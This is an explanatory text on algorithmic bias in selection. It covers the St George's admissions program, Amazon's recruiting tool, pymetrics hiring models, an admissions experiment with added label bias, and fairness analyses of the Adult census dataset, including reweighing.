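About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and its record was better than that of most London medical schools. This made Lowry and Macpherson worry about what the other schools were doing. They also pointed out that the make-up of an intake means little unless one knows the make-up of the applicants, which nobody recorded at the time.

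*Figure it out* (Younge, 1995), an article in *Times Higher Education*, gives another reason why the school noticed nothing. Clearing is the late round in which British universities fill their remaining places after exam results come out. At St George's, 37% of non-Caucasian entrants came in through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. According to Younge, non-Caucasian candidates got the grades and entered that way.

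The clearing figures are the closest this case offers to a check on the selectors' judgment, because the selectors did not mark the exams. They suggest that the first round of selection passed over people who met the academic standard, although some of those who came through clearing may have first applied elsewhere. They also show how a biased first stage can go unnoticed when a later stage partly offsets it, since anyone who checked only the composition of the student body would have found nothing wrong.

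### Exposure and aftermath

Some staff knew about the penalties for years. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw no problem. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, raised concerns about discrimination, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential.

In November 1986 Collier happened to pass an open door while Evans was entering applications. He saw questions about sex and ethnicity on the screen and asked Evans to change the answers, which produced the scores of 19 and 37. Franglen then came in. Collier told him the program was illegal, and Franglen replied, "It used to be worse." Collier and another senior lecturer, Aggrey Burke, reported the program to the Commission. Collier remembers writing the next day, while Lowry and Macpherson date the report to December.

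On 25 February 1988, the Commission published its finding that the school was guilty of racial and sexual discrimination, but it did not serve the formal notice that the law allowed. Four days later, a government minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations as proven and had revised its procedures (Hansard, 1988). The school scrapped the program, tried to trace people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. Collier's colleagues ostracised him, though he later became a professor and received a public apology. In its *Antiracism Statement of Commitment* (2021), St George's acknowledged that it had been "actively discriminating on the basis of race".

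The Commission criticised the staff as well as the program. Many of them did not know what the program contained, and those who did know had failed to report the bias. The Commission recommended that no one person should be solely responsible for any stage of selection, and that the national application form should ask about racial origin. The admissions bodies began to monitor applicants by race around 1990. This remedy was awkward because it meant collecting the same information that the program had misused, but without that information nobody could compare acceptance rates between racial groups.

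Discrimination was common in British universities at the time, and IEEE Spectrum argues that St George's was caught only because it had written its bias into a program. Collier could change two answers, keep everything else the same and see how the result changed, which nobody could have done with a panel of assessors.

### Amazon's recruiting tool

Almost everything known about Amazon's tool comes from one Reuters article, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five anonymous sources familiar with the project. Starting in 2014, a team in Edinburgh that grew to about a dozen people developed software to find promising candidates and rate each from one to five stars. The team built 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained them on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The models used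 about 50,000 terms from those résumés.

Amazon's models learned to disadvantage women without the team having to write a rule like Franglen's. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming languages, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They also penalised résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and marked down graduates of two all-women's colleges. By 2015 Amazon had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral.

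Amazon edited the models so that these terms no longer counted, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. "Executed" and "captured" carried some information about sex, and with tens of thousands of terms available, many others probably did too. Removing only the obvious terms is like deleting the group from the 2,000-applicant example and leaving the postcode in.

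Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources described a tool that hardly worked. It often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were almost random. The sources said that executives lost hope for the project. People often retell this as a company scrapping a sexist program, but the report does not show how much the tool's treatment of women contributed. It is also unclear how much harm the tool did. The sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the results.

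The report also does not give the size of the penalty, any test score or even the label, all of which one would need to explain the bias. The models may have learned to predict whom Amazon hired, whom it interviewed or who did well in the job, and each of these labels could be biased in a different way.

The usual explanation, which Dastin also gives, is that most of the résumés came from men. Lumley (2018), a statistician, objected on his blog that this should not be enough to cause the penalty. If 9,000 men and 1,000 women apply and recruiters hire 5% of each, a model that predicts hiring should give both groups a 5% chance, and the word "women's" should not improve its predictions. The word becomes useful if recruiters hired women less often than men with similar résumés. Lumley assumes that the training label was whether an applicant was accepted, and biased decisions are not the only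 possible cause of the penalty, but his argument shows that a shortage of women in the data is a weaker explanation than it sounds.

### Hiring software in use

Companies rarely let outsiders examine their hiring software, so most evidence about it is as thin as the evidence on Amazon. The main exception is *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Stanford and two other universities. It uses data from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for other employers. The data cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

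Applicants to these positions played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in the pymetrics database. Pymetrics recommended applicants who scored above 0.5, about 58% of them for the average position. Employers were likely to reject the rest without a person reviewing them.

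Bommasani and colleagues compared racial groups using the test that US regulators apply. Under this test, a selection process has an adverse impact on a group if the group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. When they pooled all the applications, no group's rate fell below that threshold. Black applicants' rate was about 90% of white applicants' rate. Pymetrics had itself published similar results.

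But US guidelines apply the test to each job separately, and pooling jobs can hide differences between them. Suppose a company's models recommend 70% of Black and 60% of white applicants for warehouse work, but 30% of Black and 40% of white applicants for finance. If the same number of people from each group apply for each kind of job, both groups have an overall rate of 50%, but the Black rate in finance is three-quarters of the white rate.

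The researchers therefore repeated the test for every position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant results by chance, so they applied a stricter threshold.

| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
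|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

If the models for the affected positions had recommended Black and Asian applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, about 40,800 more of their applications would have gone forward. The true figure is probably higher, because about 60% of applicants did not state their race. Adverse impact by gender was much rarer, affecting women in 17 positions and men in one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, says that 26% of Black applicants applied to affected positions, but the paper puts that figure at 31%. In the paper, 26% is the share of Black applicants' applications that went to those positions.

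Bana told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the result was a surprise, because the company's published audits, which had pooled the data, had shown no measurable bias.

The study also found that 10% of people who applied for four positions received no recommendation. If each model had independently rejected 42% of applicants, the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates vary between positions, but the researchers allowed for that and still found more repeated rejections than chance would produce. They found no such excess in an earlier experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. A likely reason for the repeated rejections is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, and its models weighted them in similar ways. An applicant whom one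 employer treats unfairly can try another, but that helps less if the same company's models screen applicants for both.

### Whether the training data caused the disparities

The study cannot establish whether the disparities came from the training data. It is plausible that they did, because pymetrics built its models from data on current employees, and who is employed depends partly on past hiring decisions. If an employer had discriminated, some groups would have been largely missing from the examples it supplied.

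The design could also produce a disparity without any discrimination, because Lumley's argument does not apply to it. Suppose that 90% of an employer's staff in a role are white, compared with 60% of the people in the database, and that a model trains on 100 people from each group. Employees would then make up 90 of the 150 white people in the training data (60%), but only 10 of the 50 others (20%). Any game result that carries information about race would therefore help predict who is an employee, even if the employer had hired fairly from applicants who were 90% white.

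Pymetrics tried to prevent this by adjusting its models. Outside researchers, in a study the company funded, found that the seven models they inspected had to avoid adverse impact during training. A model that meets this condition on its training data can still fail it on actual applicants if they differ from the people in the database.

Bommasani and colleagues could not see how pymetrics had developed its models, and had no independent measure of how suitable the applicants were or how well the models identified suitable people. They therefore could not tell whether the adverse impact came from biased training examples or from another cause, such as games that measure some groups less accurately or real differences in suitability among the applicants for a given job. This doesn't weaken the finding of adverse impact, which can be enough to start an investigation under US law but does not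 prove that an employer broke the law. To trace the cause, researchers would need the training data for the affected models and a later measure of job performance, ideally including people the models had not recommended.

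## Graduate admissions: an experiment with bias added to the labels

The pymetrics researchers had difficulty tracing bias to its source. Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They took real admissions scores, treated them as the truth, raised the men's scores, lowered the women's, and trained models on the altered scores. Because they knew the size of the bias, they could measure how much of it the models reproduced and compare ways of removing it.

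### The altered scores

The data are 1,112 applications to a large master's programme in public policy, all from the 2025–26 admissions cycle. Each includes a résumé, transcripts, three letters of recommendation, several short essays, test scores and other structured information. Admissions officers gave each application between 4 and 20 points, and most received between 10 and 17.

Write Y for the officers' score and Y′ for the altered one. Then

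Y′ = Y + Z for a man

Y′ = Y − Z for a woman

where Z is a random number drawn separately for each applicant, with a mean of b and a standard deviation of 1. Isley and colleagues varied b, the male advantage, from 0 to 2.5 points. Since men gain b on average and women lose it, the gap between them shifts by 2b, or 5 points at the top of the range. That is a very large bias on a scale where most people fall within seven points of each other.

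The researchers used text embeddings to turn the documents into features. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers call these numbers "black-box" features because the individual numbers have no meaning a person could name. Isley and colleagues kept 250 numbers for each of the four kinds of document, or about 1,000 per applicant, and added some of the structured data. They left out gender and other demographic fields because a real admissions model probably could not legally use them.

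They then fitted ridge regressions, a type of linear regression that keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, which matters when there are almost as many features as applicants. They tested the models carefully by the standards of the first section, using ten-fold cross-validation with a second round inside each training portion to choose how strongly to limit the weights.

### Swapping the gender cues

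Social scientists measure discrimination with correspondence experiments, also known as audit studies. In a famous 2004 study, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers applications that differed only in the applicant's name. Applications from "Emily" and "Greg" received more callbacks than those from "Lakisha" and "Jamal".

Changing the name is not enough to change the apparent gender of a master's applicant, because three letter writers may refer to the applicant as "she" throughout. Isley and colleagues therefore followed the approach of *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), which handles many cues at once. They used language models to write a male and a female version of each applicant's essays, letters and résumé. The two versions differed in pronouns, titles, words such as "daughter", and membership of single-sex organisations.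 For example, an Eagle Scout might become a recipient of the Girl Scout Gold Award. They also gave each version the name of a past applicant of the matching gender from the same country. They did not change interests and occupations that are merely more common in one gender, such as ballet or engineering.

The audit gap is the average prediction for the male versions minus the average prediction for the female versions. It should be zero if these cues don't affect the model's predictions.

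The first section's derivation predicts how large the gap should be. A model fitted to the altered scores adds to each prediction the average bias among similar applications. Let π be the probability, judging from the embedding, that an application came from a man. The average bias for such an application is

πb − (1 − π)b = (2π − 1)b

so a change in π moves the prediction by 2b times that change. The audit gap is that amount plus the baseline, which is the gap that a model trained on the true scores would have:

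audit gap = baseline + 2b × (π for the male version − π for the female version)

Isley and colleagues measured an average change in π of 0.91. The baseline was −0.64 ± 0.56, so a model trained on the true scores slightly favoured women. The formula therefore predicts a gap in men's favour of −0.64 + 2 × 0.91 = 1.18 points when b is 1, and −0.64 + 5 × 0.91 = 3.91 points when b is 2.5. The measured gaps broadly followed the formula.

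The models thus passed on about nine-tenths of the added bias without seeing the gender field. They could do this because gender can be predicted almost perfectly from the embeddings. Isley and colleagues trained separate models to predict gender from the plain embeddings, and these reached an AUC of 99.6%, meaning that they almost always gave a randomly chosen man a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen woman. With embeddings from a smaller open-source model, the AUC was still 98.2%, but swapping the cues changed π by only 0.67 on average, so less of the bias was passed on.

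To see how this would affect a class, the researchers ranked applicants by predicted score and admitted the top 20%, or about 220 people. The share of women among them fell steeply as b rose, reaching effectively zero at b = 2.5. The average true score of the class also fell, because less qualified men took the places of better qualified women.

### An audit gap without biased labels

The baseline of −0.64 needs explaining because it comes from models trained to predict the officers' real scores. The officers may have favoured women. Isley and colleagues propose another possible explanation, omitted-variable bias. If the features leave out something that affects the score and differs between men and women, the model will use gender as a stand-in for it.

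Suppose that officers score applicants only on their grades, and that women in this pool score one point higher on average because of their grades. A model with access to the grades doesn't need gender to predict the scores. Without the grades, a model that can detect gender is most accurate when it predicts one point more for women. Every label is correct, yet changing "he" to "she" raises the predicted score by a point. This puts men with excellent grades at a disadvantage and benefits women with poor ones.

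For a linear model, the researchers write the gap as a sum. Each feature contributes the average amount by which it changes when the cues are swapped, multiplied by its weight in the model:

audit gap = s₁w₁ + s₂w₂ + …

The weights depend on which other features the model is given, so adding a missing feature can change the result of an audit of the same applicants. Here, the embeddings captured past academic performance poorly. When Isley and colleagues added detailed measures of it, along with other criteria that the officers used, the gap almost disappeared. With those criteria held fixed, men's real scores were 0.17 points higher than women's (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.41), so the officers do not seem to have favoured women.

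This makes the Amazon case harder to interpret. In the first version of their paper, from May 2026, Isley and colleagues cited the Amazon model's penalty for the word "women's" as ostensibly reflecting bias in past hiring. The result on missing features, which they added in a revision that December, allows another explanation. Suppose Amazon's recruiters relied on a coding test that résumés don't mention, and the women who happened to apply did somewhat worse on it than the men. A model given only résumés would then penalize "women's" even if the recruiters had treated everyone alike. Lumley's point was that the word becomes useful for prediction when recruiters hire fewer women than men with similar résumés, and this can happen without prejudice when recruiters use information that is missing from the résumés.

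Nobody can tell which explanation is right without knowing what the recruiters could see beyond the résumés. Either way, a woman whose résumé contained the word would score lower than a man with the same record. Missing features may explain the penalty, but a company could not show that it was fair to her just by showing that the labels were accurate.

The added bias and the baseline can also cancel. By the formula, the audit gap here is zero when b is about 0.35, so a model trained on scores tilted against women by 0.7 points would have passed the audit.

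### Taking gender out

The most direct remedy, called orthogonalisation, is to remove gender from the embedding itself. Isley and colleagues did this by adjusting each feature so that it was uncorrelated with gender. If the features carried no information at all about gender, the admitted class would have to contain the same proportion of women as the applicants. This is demographic parity, and it would hold back whichever group was better qualified. Isley and colleagues add that American courts might treat the method as illegal gender balancing. In their tests, a moderate audit gap remained and the admitted class was weaker than with the best alternative.

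Redaction replaces "he" and "she" with "they", and the name with a placeholder, before the text is embedded. A model that uses redacted text always passes the audit, because the male and female versions of an application become identical. But models could still predict gender from the redacted applications with an AUC of 81.3%, using small differences in content and wording.

The audit can't measure the effect of these remaining clues, but the formula gives a rough estimate. For real applicants, the effect depends on the difference in average π between actual men and actual women. If the two groups are the same size and their gender scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 81% corresponds to a difference of about 0.3. With b at 2.5, the added bias would still put women at a disadvantage of about 1.5 points relative to men, even though the audit gap was exactly zero.

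Other researchers have had similar trouble with redaction. Parasurama and Sedoc (2021), in *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, used 709,000 résumés from eight American IT firms and compared men and women with similar skills and experience. After they removed names, gendered words and hobbies, a language model could still predict gender with an AUC of 82%. They then deleted the most revealing words, thousands at a time, and lowered the AUC to about 70% before a second model, which predicted callbacks, began to do worse. The 70% figure probably understates how much gender information remained, because they did not retrain the gender model on the shortened résumés, and a retrained model might have found other clues.

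Some of the clues may come from language models used to write the applications. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had language models write German résumés from 30 anonymous job-seekers' profiles, using 40 different names for each profile, half of them male. They then removed the names and neutralised gendered job titles. Simple classifiers could still reliably tell the "male" résumés from the "female" ones, although the qualifications were identical, because the language models had used slightly different neutral words depending on the name. This could matter for admissions too. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) found that most applicants to a large American public policy programme in the 2025 cycle had submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited it.

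A third remedy, called marginalisation, leaves the model unchanged and changes how the school uses it. The school scores the male and female versions of each application and takes a weighted average of the two scores. This also guarantees a clean audit, and it generally worked better than orthogonalisation or redaction. But it removes the whole effect of the gender cues, including the part that made up for missing information. Women in this pool had stronger academic records, which the model lacked, and the gender cues had stood in for them. With neither the cues nor the records, the school would have admitted too few women and a weaker class.

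### Scoring against a rubric

Isley and colleagues propose using only the information that admissions officers consider relevant, instead of starting with everything and removing gender. They developed a rubric of 396 criteria by working from the programme's scoring guide and watching the officers make decisions. Of these criteria, 335 come from transcripts and cover things such as majors, honours and grades in particular subjects. Another 39 come from the letters, 14 from the essays and 8 from the résumé. A language model read each application and filled in the values, which served as features in place of the embedding.

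These features predicted gender with an AUC of only 61.7%, so by the same rough calculation as before, models trained on them would pass on about 4% of the added bias. The audit gap stayed close to zero however large the male advantage was. At every level of b, the rubric models also admitted the class with the best gender balance and the highest true scores. Adding the embeddings back to the rubric brought the bias back, so the protection came from leaving the embeddings out.

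The rubric was already ahead in quality when b was zero, so part of its lead has nothing to do with bias. The embeddings had missed much of what was in the transcripts. The comparison also favours the rubric because the "true" scores are the officers' own, and the researchers had built the rubric from the officers' guide and revised it when early models disagreed sharply with the officers' judgments. When the researchers compared the admitted classes by earlier grades and by scores on the GRE, a standardised test for graduate applicants, the rubric models were competitive but did not always come first.

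### The test score picks the wrong model

A school with only the altered scores would have had no reason to choose the rubric. Isley and colleagues calculated each model's root-mean-square error, the square root of its average squared error, against both the altered and the true scores. The plain embeddings had the lower error against the altered scores, but the rubric had the lower error against the true ones.

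This is the reversal derived in the first section. A model that recognises gender can add b for every man and subtract b for every woman. This lowers its average squared error on the altered scores by about b² and raises it on the true scores by about the same amount. At b = 2.5, each change is about 6.25.

The model that used only the rubric could not make this adjustment because the rubric contained too little information about gender. The model also lost little by leaving out the embeddings. If officers base their scores on the rubric's criteria, any difference between the embeddings of two applicants with the same rubric values is useful mainly for predicting the bias. This is an example of Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' result that extra features can make predictions of the target worse.

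The cross-validation was sound, but it would have led the school to choose the model that admitted almost no women. The researchers could see that the two measures disagreed only because they had kept the original scores, which a school with truly biased records would not have.

### How far the results carry

The added bias depended only on gender. The formula relies on this, since it assumes that within each gender the bias is unrelated to the rest of the application. A prejudiced assessor might instead be hardest on women with children, or might mark women down only in quantitative subjects.

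The researchers tested a bias tied to the content of an application. They gave extra points to people who had majored in economics, business or engineering, most of whom were men, and took points from everyone else. The rubric models still had almost no audit gap and still admitted more women than the embedding models. But the quality of the class they admitted declined as the advantage grew, and eventually fell below that of the embedding models. The rubric lists majors, as it should, so the models could learn to overvalue the favoured ones. Isley and colleagues had exempted these three features from the restraint on weights, which made the bias easier to learn, but the problem is general. If biased assessors undervalue public service because more women do it, a rubric model that includes public service will give it too little weight, and swapping names and pronouns would not reveal this.

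Other checks were more encouraging. Adding an advantage for white applicants to the labels produced a similar pattern, and embeddings predicted race with an AUC of 91.9%. The researchers also replaced the officers' scores with first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who enrolled in 2024. Grades are less likely to reflect an admissions officer's prejudice, and models using the rubric again picked better students than models using embeddings. However, this test could only include admitted students.

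These results come from a single programme and from one language model filling in the rubric. When that model read male and female versions of the same documents, its average answers were the same on most criteria but shifted detectably on a few. The program that fills in a rubric can therefore reintroduce some bias. The method also takes a lot of work, and it would be harder to apply where assessors disagree about what they are looking for or can't put it into words.

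### Comparing three kinds of bias

The audit gap formula multiplies label bias by the strength of the gender cues. Ceccon and colleagues provide evidence on this from a wider range of data. In the experiments described in the first section, they varied label bias, proxies and under-representation separately.

The table gives results for six comparisons. The first column of figures shows how well the other features predict the group, measured by AUC. The remaining columns show the gap between the two groups in the share of positive cases that the model finds, measured on unaltered test data.

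| Prediction and groups | AUC for group | No bias added | Group removed from training | 20% of its positives switched | All its positives switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income, by marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Low local crime, by race | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| High income, by sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin tumours, by skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
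| Good credit, by age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| No reoffending, by race | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

Label bias did the most harm, and it widened the gap most where the proxies were strong. As Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies one at a time, switching labels affected the gap less and less. Removing a whole group from the training data clearly made the results worse in only one of these six comparisons, income by sex.

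The last row shows the effect of switching all the positive labels of Black defendants. The model found only 7% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%, and 22% of the white defendants who did not reoffend, down from 85%. Because the features did not separate the groups well, the model predicted reoffending more often for both, and the gap between them hardly changed. A fairness measure that only compares groups would miss this drop in accuracy for defendants who did not reoffend.

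Ceccon and colleagues also conclude that when a fifth of a group's positive labels are wrong, it can be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence is thin, because in most comparisons the difference was no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The clearest exception was income by marital status. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They advise using scarce, carefully labelled data from disadvantaged groups for testing first, and looking for several possible labels instead of relying on one.

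An ordinary dataset has no unaltered labels to test against. For such datasets, Ceccon and colleagues propose a "data bias profile" of three numbers. The first is the difference between the groups' shares of the data, and the second is the AUC for predicting the group from the other features. The third is meant to detect label bias. It measures how much worse a model is at ranking positive cases above negative ones when the disadvantaged group is involved, because corrupted labels should make that group's cases harder to tell apart.

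When the researchers added each bias on purpose, the matching number generally rose and the other two stayed fairly steady, although the label-bias number barely moved on the reoffending data. The profile also gave a useful hint about when removing a proxy would help. In the income data, it showed strong proxies for marital status, and removing the strongest one made the model's predictions much more equal. In an employment dataset, where the proxies for race were weak, the same step made almost no difference. But the profile has no thresholds for how much bias is too much, and it may be unable to distinguish corrupted labels from accurate records of a real difference between groups.

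## The Adult census dataset: accurate records of unequal incomes

In the admissions experiment, the researchers knew which labels were wrong because they had altered them. Adult, the dataset fairness researchers have used most, has few wrong labels. It describes 48,842 people from a 1994 US government survey, and the task is to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. About 30% of the men did, compared with 11% of the women. The survey did not misrecord the women's incomes, but a model trained on Adult still learns this difference, and learning it improves the model's score on the test set.

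### The survey and the split

In 1996, Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker of the computer company Silicon Graphics gave Adult to the UCI repository, a public collection of machine-learning datasets, as a test of prediction methods. They described it as a "hard domain with a nice number of records" in notes reproduced in the University of Toronto's *The Adult dataset*. Becker selected people over 16 who worked and had some income, which left about twice as many men as women. The file comes with a fixed random split of 32,561 people for training and 16,281 for testing. Its 14 features include age, education, occupation, marital status, weekly hours, race and sex.

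A model that predicts "below $50,000" for everyone misclassifies 24% of people. The best methods in the 1996 notes misclassified 14%, and so did ordinary models more than twenty years later, which suggests that the features don't contain much more information about income.

The labels come from what people told the Census Bureau. Trained interviewers questioned a sample designed to represent the US population (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). However, people tend to under-report their income in surveys, about 7% of the records have missing values, and the Bureau capped large capital gains at $99,999 to protect people's identities. These faults are unlikely to explain a 19-point gap between men and women. In the terms of the first section, Adult mainly contains historical bias rather than label bias.

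### What a model learns from the data

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, trained a decision tree on Adult. The share of men with incomes above $50,000 exceeded the share of women by 19.45 percentage points in the data and by 16.48 points in the tree's predictions. When they removed the sex column and retrained the tree, the gap in its predictions was 16.65 points.

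Removing the sex column achieved nothing because the data contain proxies for sex, such as household relationship, whose values include "Husband" and "Wife". Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect, after the practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods.

The gap in the predictions is not an error if their purpose is to describe incomes in 1994. A perfect model would place 30.4% of men and 10.9% of women above the line, so it would fail demographic parity. The way to pass with the fewest errors is to move about 3,150 women above the line who did not earn that much, which makes the model misclassify 6.4% of all the people in the file. If the total number of predicted high earners has to stay the same, the model must move about 2,100 women up and as many men down, and it then misclassifies 8.6%. Kamiran and Calders prove that no perfect model can reach parity with fewer errors.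 Real models usually lose less accuracy, because they can reach parity by changing their least certain predictions, some of which were already wrong.

A shop that wants to know what its customers can spend has a reason to prefer the accurate model. But an employer who used the same model to set salary offers would continue the effects of whatever had kept women's pay down.

The law sometimes forbids basing decisions on a difference between groups even when the difference is real. Kamiran and Calders give the example of a bank that cannot observe whether a borrower's family would help with the mortgage if the borrower lost their job. If such help is more common in some ethnic groups, ethnicity would make the bank's predictions more accurate, but using it would be illegal. They also cite a 2011 European Court of Justice ruling that insurers could no longer charge women less than men, despite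 clear evidence that male drivers have more accidents. People can therefore object to a model trained on Adult even if they accept that all its labels are correct.

Researchers cannot settle the disagreement using Adult alone, because whether the gap matters depends on how the predictions are used. Fabris and colleagues call the task contrived, and its predictions do not inform any real decision, such as whether to give someone a loan or a job.

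### The $50,000 line

Kohavi and Becker's file records only whether each person's income was above or below $50,000, so for 25 years nobody could check how much results depended on that threshold. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) recovered the incomes in *Retiring Adult*. The documentation named only a "1994 Census database", which could mean several surveys. They guessed that the source was the annual income supplement to the Current Population Survey, which has more than 400 variables, and looked for the variables that matched Adult's columns. They accepted a variable only if every row of Adult had a row in the survey with the same values for that variable and all those already matched. They matched 13 of the 15 columns this way, and a fourteenth, country of birth, except for a few countries. Their reconstruction has 49,531 people, slightly more than the original, and gives each person's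 income in dollars.

The median income in 1994 was $26,000, so the $50,000 threshold was high. It was at the 76th percentile for the whole population, the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. As a result, a logistic regression trained on Adult performs better on these two groups, although models often perform worse on disadvantaged groups.

| | Below $50,000 | Accuracy of logistic regression | Gain over always predicting "below" |
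|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 76% | 85.0% | 9.0 points |
| Black people | 88% | 91.4% | 3.4 points |
| Women | 89% | 92.7% | 3.7 points |

The accuracy is high because most members of these groups earned less than $50,000. Out of 1,000 women, about 890 did, so a model that predicts "below" for every woman scores 89% and misses all 110 high earners. The logistic regression scores less than four points higher. Accuracy therefore makes the model look as if it works best for women and Black people, although it has learned less about which of them earn a high income.

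Ding and colleagues trained gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, on the reconstructed data. The model classified 86.4% of people correctly, but it correctly identified only 58.0% of the white high earners and 46.5% of the Black high earners.

Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000, and at each value tried three ways of achieving demographic parity. One method changes the features before training to hide which group a person belongs to. Another imposes parity during training. The third leaves the trained model unchanged and applies a different cut-off to its scores for each group.

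How well each method worked depended on the income threshold. Achieving parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. This is probably because a threshold close to the median leaves more people in the favoured group above it, so the gap between groups can be larger and more predictions have to change. A paper that tests a method only on Adult is therefore likely to underestimate how much fairness reduces accuracy.

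Moving the income threshold also changed how the fairness measures traded off against each other. As the threshold rose, the method that imposed parity during training produced a steadily larger gap between groups in the share of high earners it correctly identified. Near the top of the range, there were too few high earners to estimate this gap precisely enough for a useful comparison of methods. Hundreds of papers had compared methods at a single threshold, which Kohavi and Becker had picked for another purpose.

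### Other states and later years

Ding and colleagues also published replacement data in a software package called folktables. It uses the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires them to respond. The package's five tasks are to predict income, employment, public health insurance coverage, commuting time and whether someone has recently moved. Each task is available for every state and Puerto Rico for each year from 2014 to 2018. The income task, ACSIncome, covers 1.66 million people in 2018.

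Having separate datasets for each state let Ding and colleagues train an income model in one state and test it in the other 49. Its accuracy and the racial gap in its predictions rose in some states and fell in others, with no obvious pattern. When they chose cut-offs that gave Black and white people equal rates of positive predictions in the training state, the rates were often unequal elsewhere. The cut-offs needed for equal rates depend on how each group's scores are distributed, which differs between states. Fairness results, like accuracy results, may therefore hold only for the source of the test data.

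The accuracy lost by using separate cut-offs also varied by state, from less than 1% in some to close to 5% in others. With separate cut-offs for Black and white people, a single national model was right 79.2% of the time and separate state models 80.2%. Both approaches came close to parity nationally.

Results held up better over time. A model trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate on each later year's data up to 2018, but the racial gap in its predictions hardly changed, and a model that satisfied parity in 2014 still did in 2018.

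Collecting more or newer data, as is often suggested, may not close gaps between groups. Adult's replacement has about 32 times as many people and is 24 years newer, yet the gap between white and Black people in the share of high earners that the model correctly identified was 14.8 points, compared with 11.5 in the 1994 data. The comparison is rough because incomes rose, moving $50,000 from about the 76th percentile in the 1994 data to the 63rd in the 2018 data, so the two models were doing different tasks. But Ding and colleagues have a good reason to doubt that more data would help. Ten facts about a person do not determine income, so some errors will remain however many people are in the training set. A clear photograph, by contrast, contains enough information to identify what it shows, so errors can in principle fall to zero for everyone. If the groups in the income data also have different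 shares of high earners, a model cannot both be calibrated and have equal error rates.

### Correction by reweighting

Reweighting changes how much each training example counts without changing its features or label. Kamiran and Calders illustrate their version, which they call reweighing, with ten job applicants. Four of the five men were accepted, but only two of the five women.

The analyst first works out how common each combination of sex and outcome would be if the two were unrelated. Half the applicants are women and 60% of all applicants were accepted, so accepted women should make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the file. They actually make up 20%. The weight is the expected share divided by the actual share:

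weight = (share of the group × share of the label) / share with both

For accepted women this is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5.

| | Number | Expected share | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, accepted | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Women, rejected | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Men, accepted | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Men, rejected | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

After weighting, three out of five women and three out of five men count as accepted. The analyst then fits a model as usual, but multiplies each example's loss by its weight. An error on an accepted woman adds twice as much to the total loss as the same error on an accepted man.

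On Adult, the same formula gives a weight of 2.19 to a woman earning more than $50,000 and 0.85 to a woman earning less. For men, the weights are 0.79 and 1.09. Reweighing kept accuracy high in Kamiran and Calders's tests, but it removed less of the gap than their other methods. The weights make sex and income unrelated only in the training data. The test set is unweighted, and the women in it still tend to have the features of lower earners. A related method, which duplicates or deletes borderline cases, removed more of the gap. With a decision tree, it cut the gap from 16.48 points to 3.32, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%.

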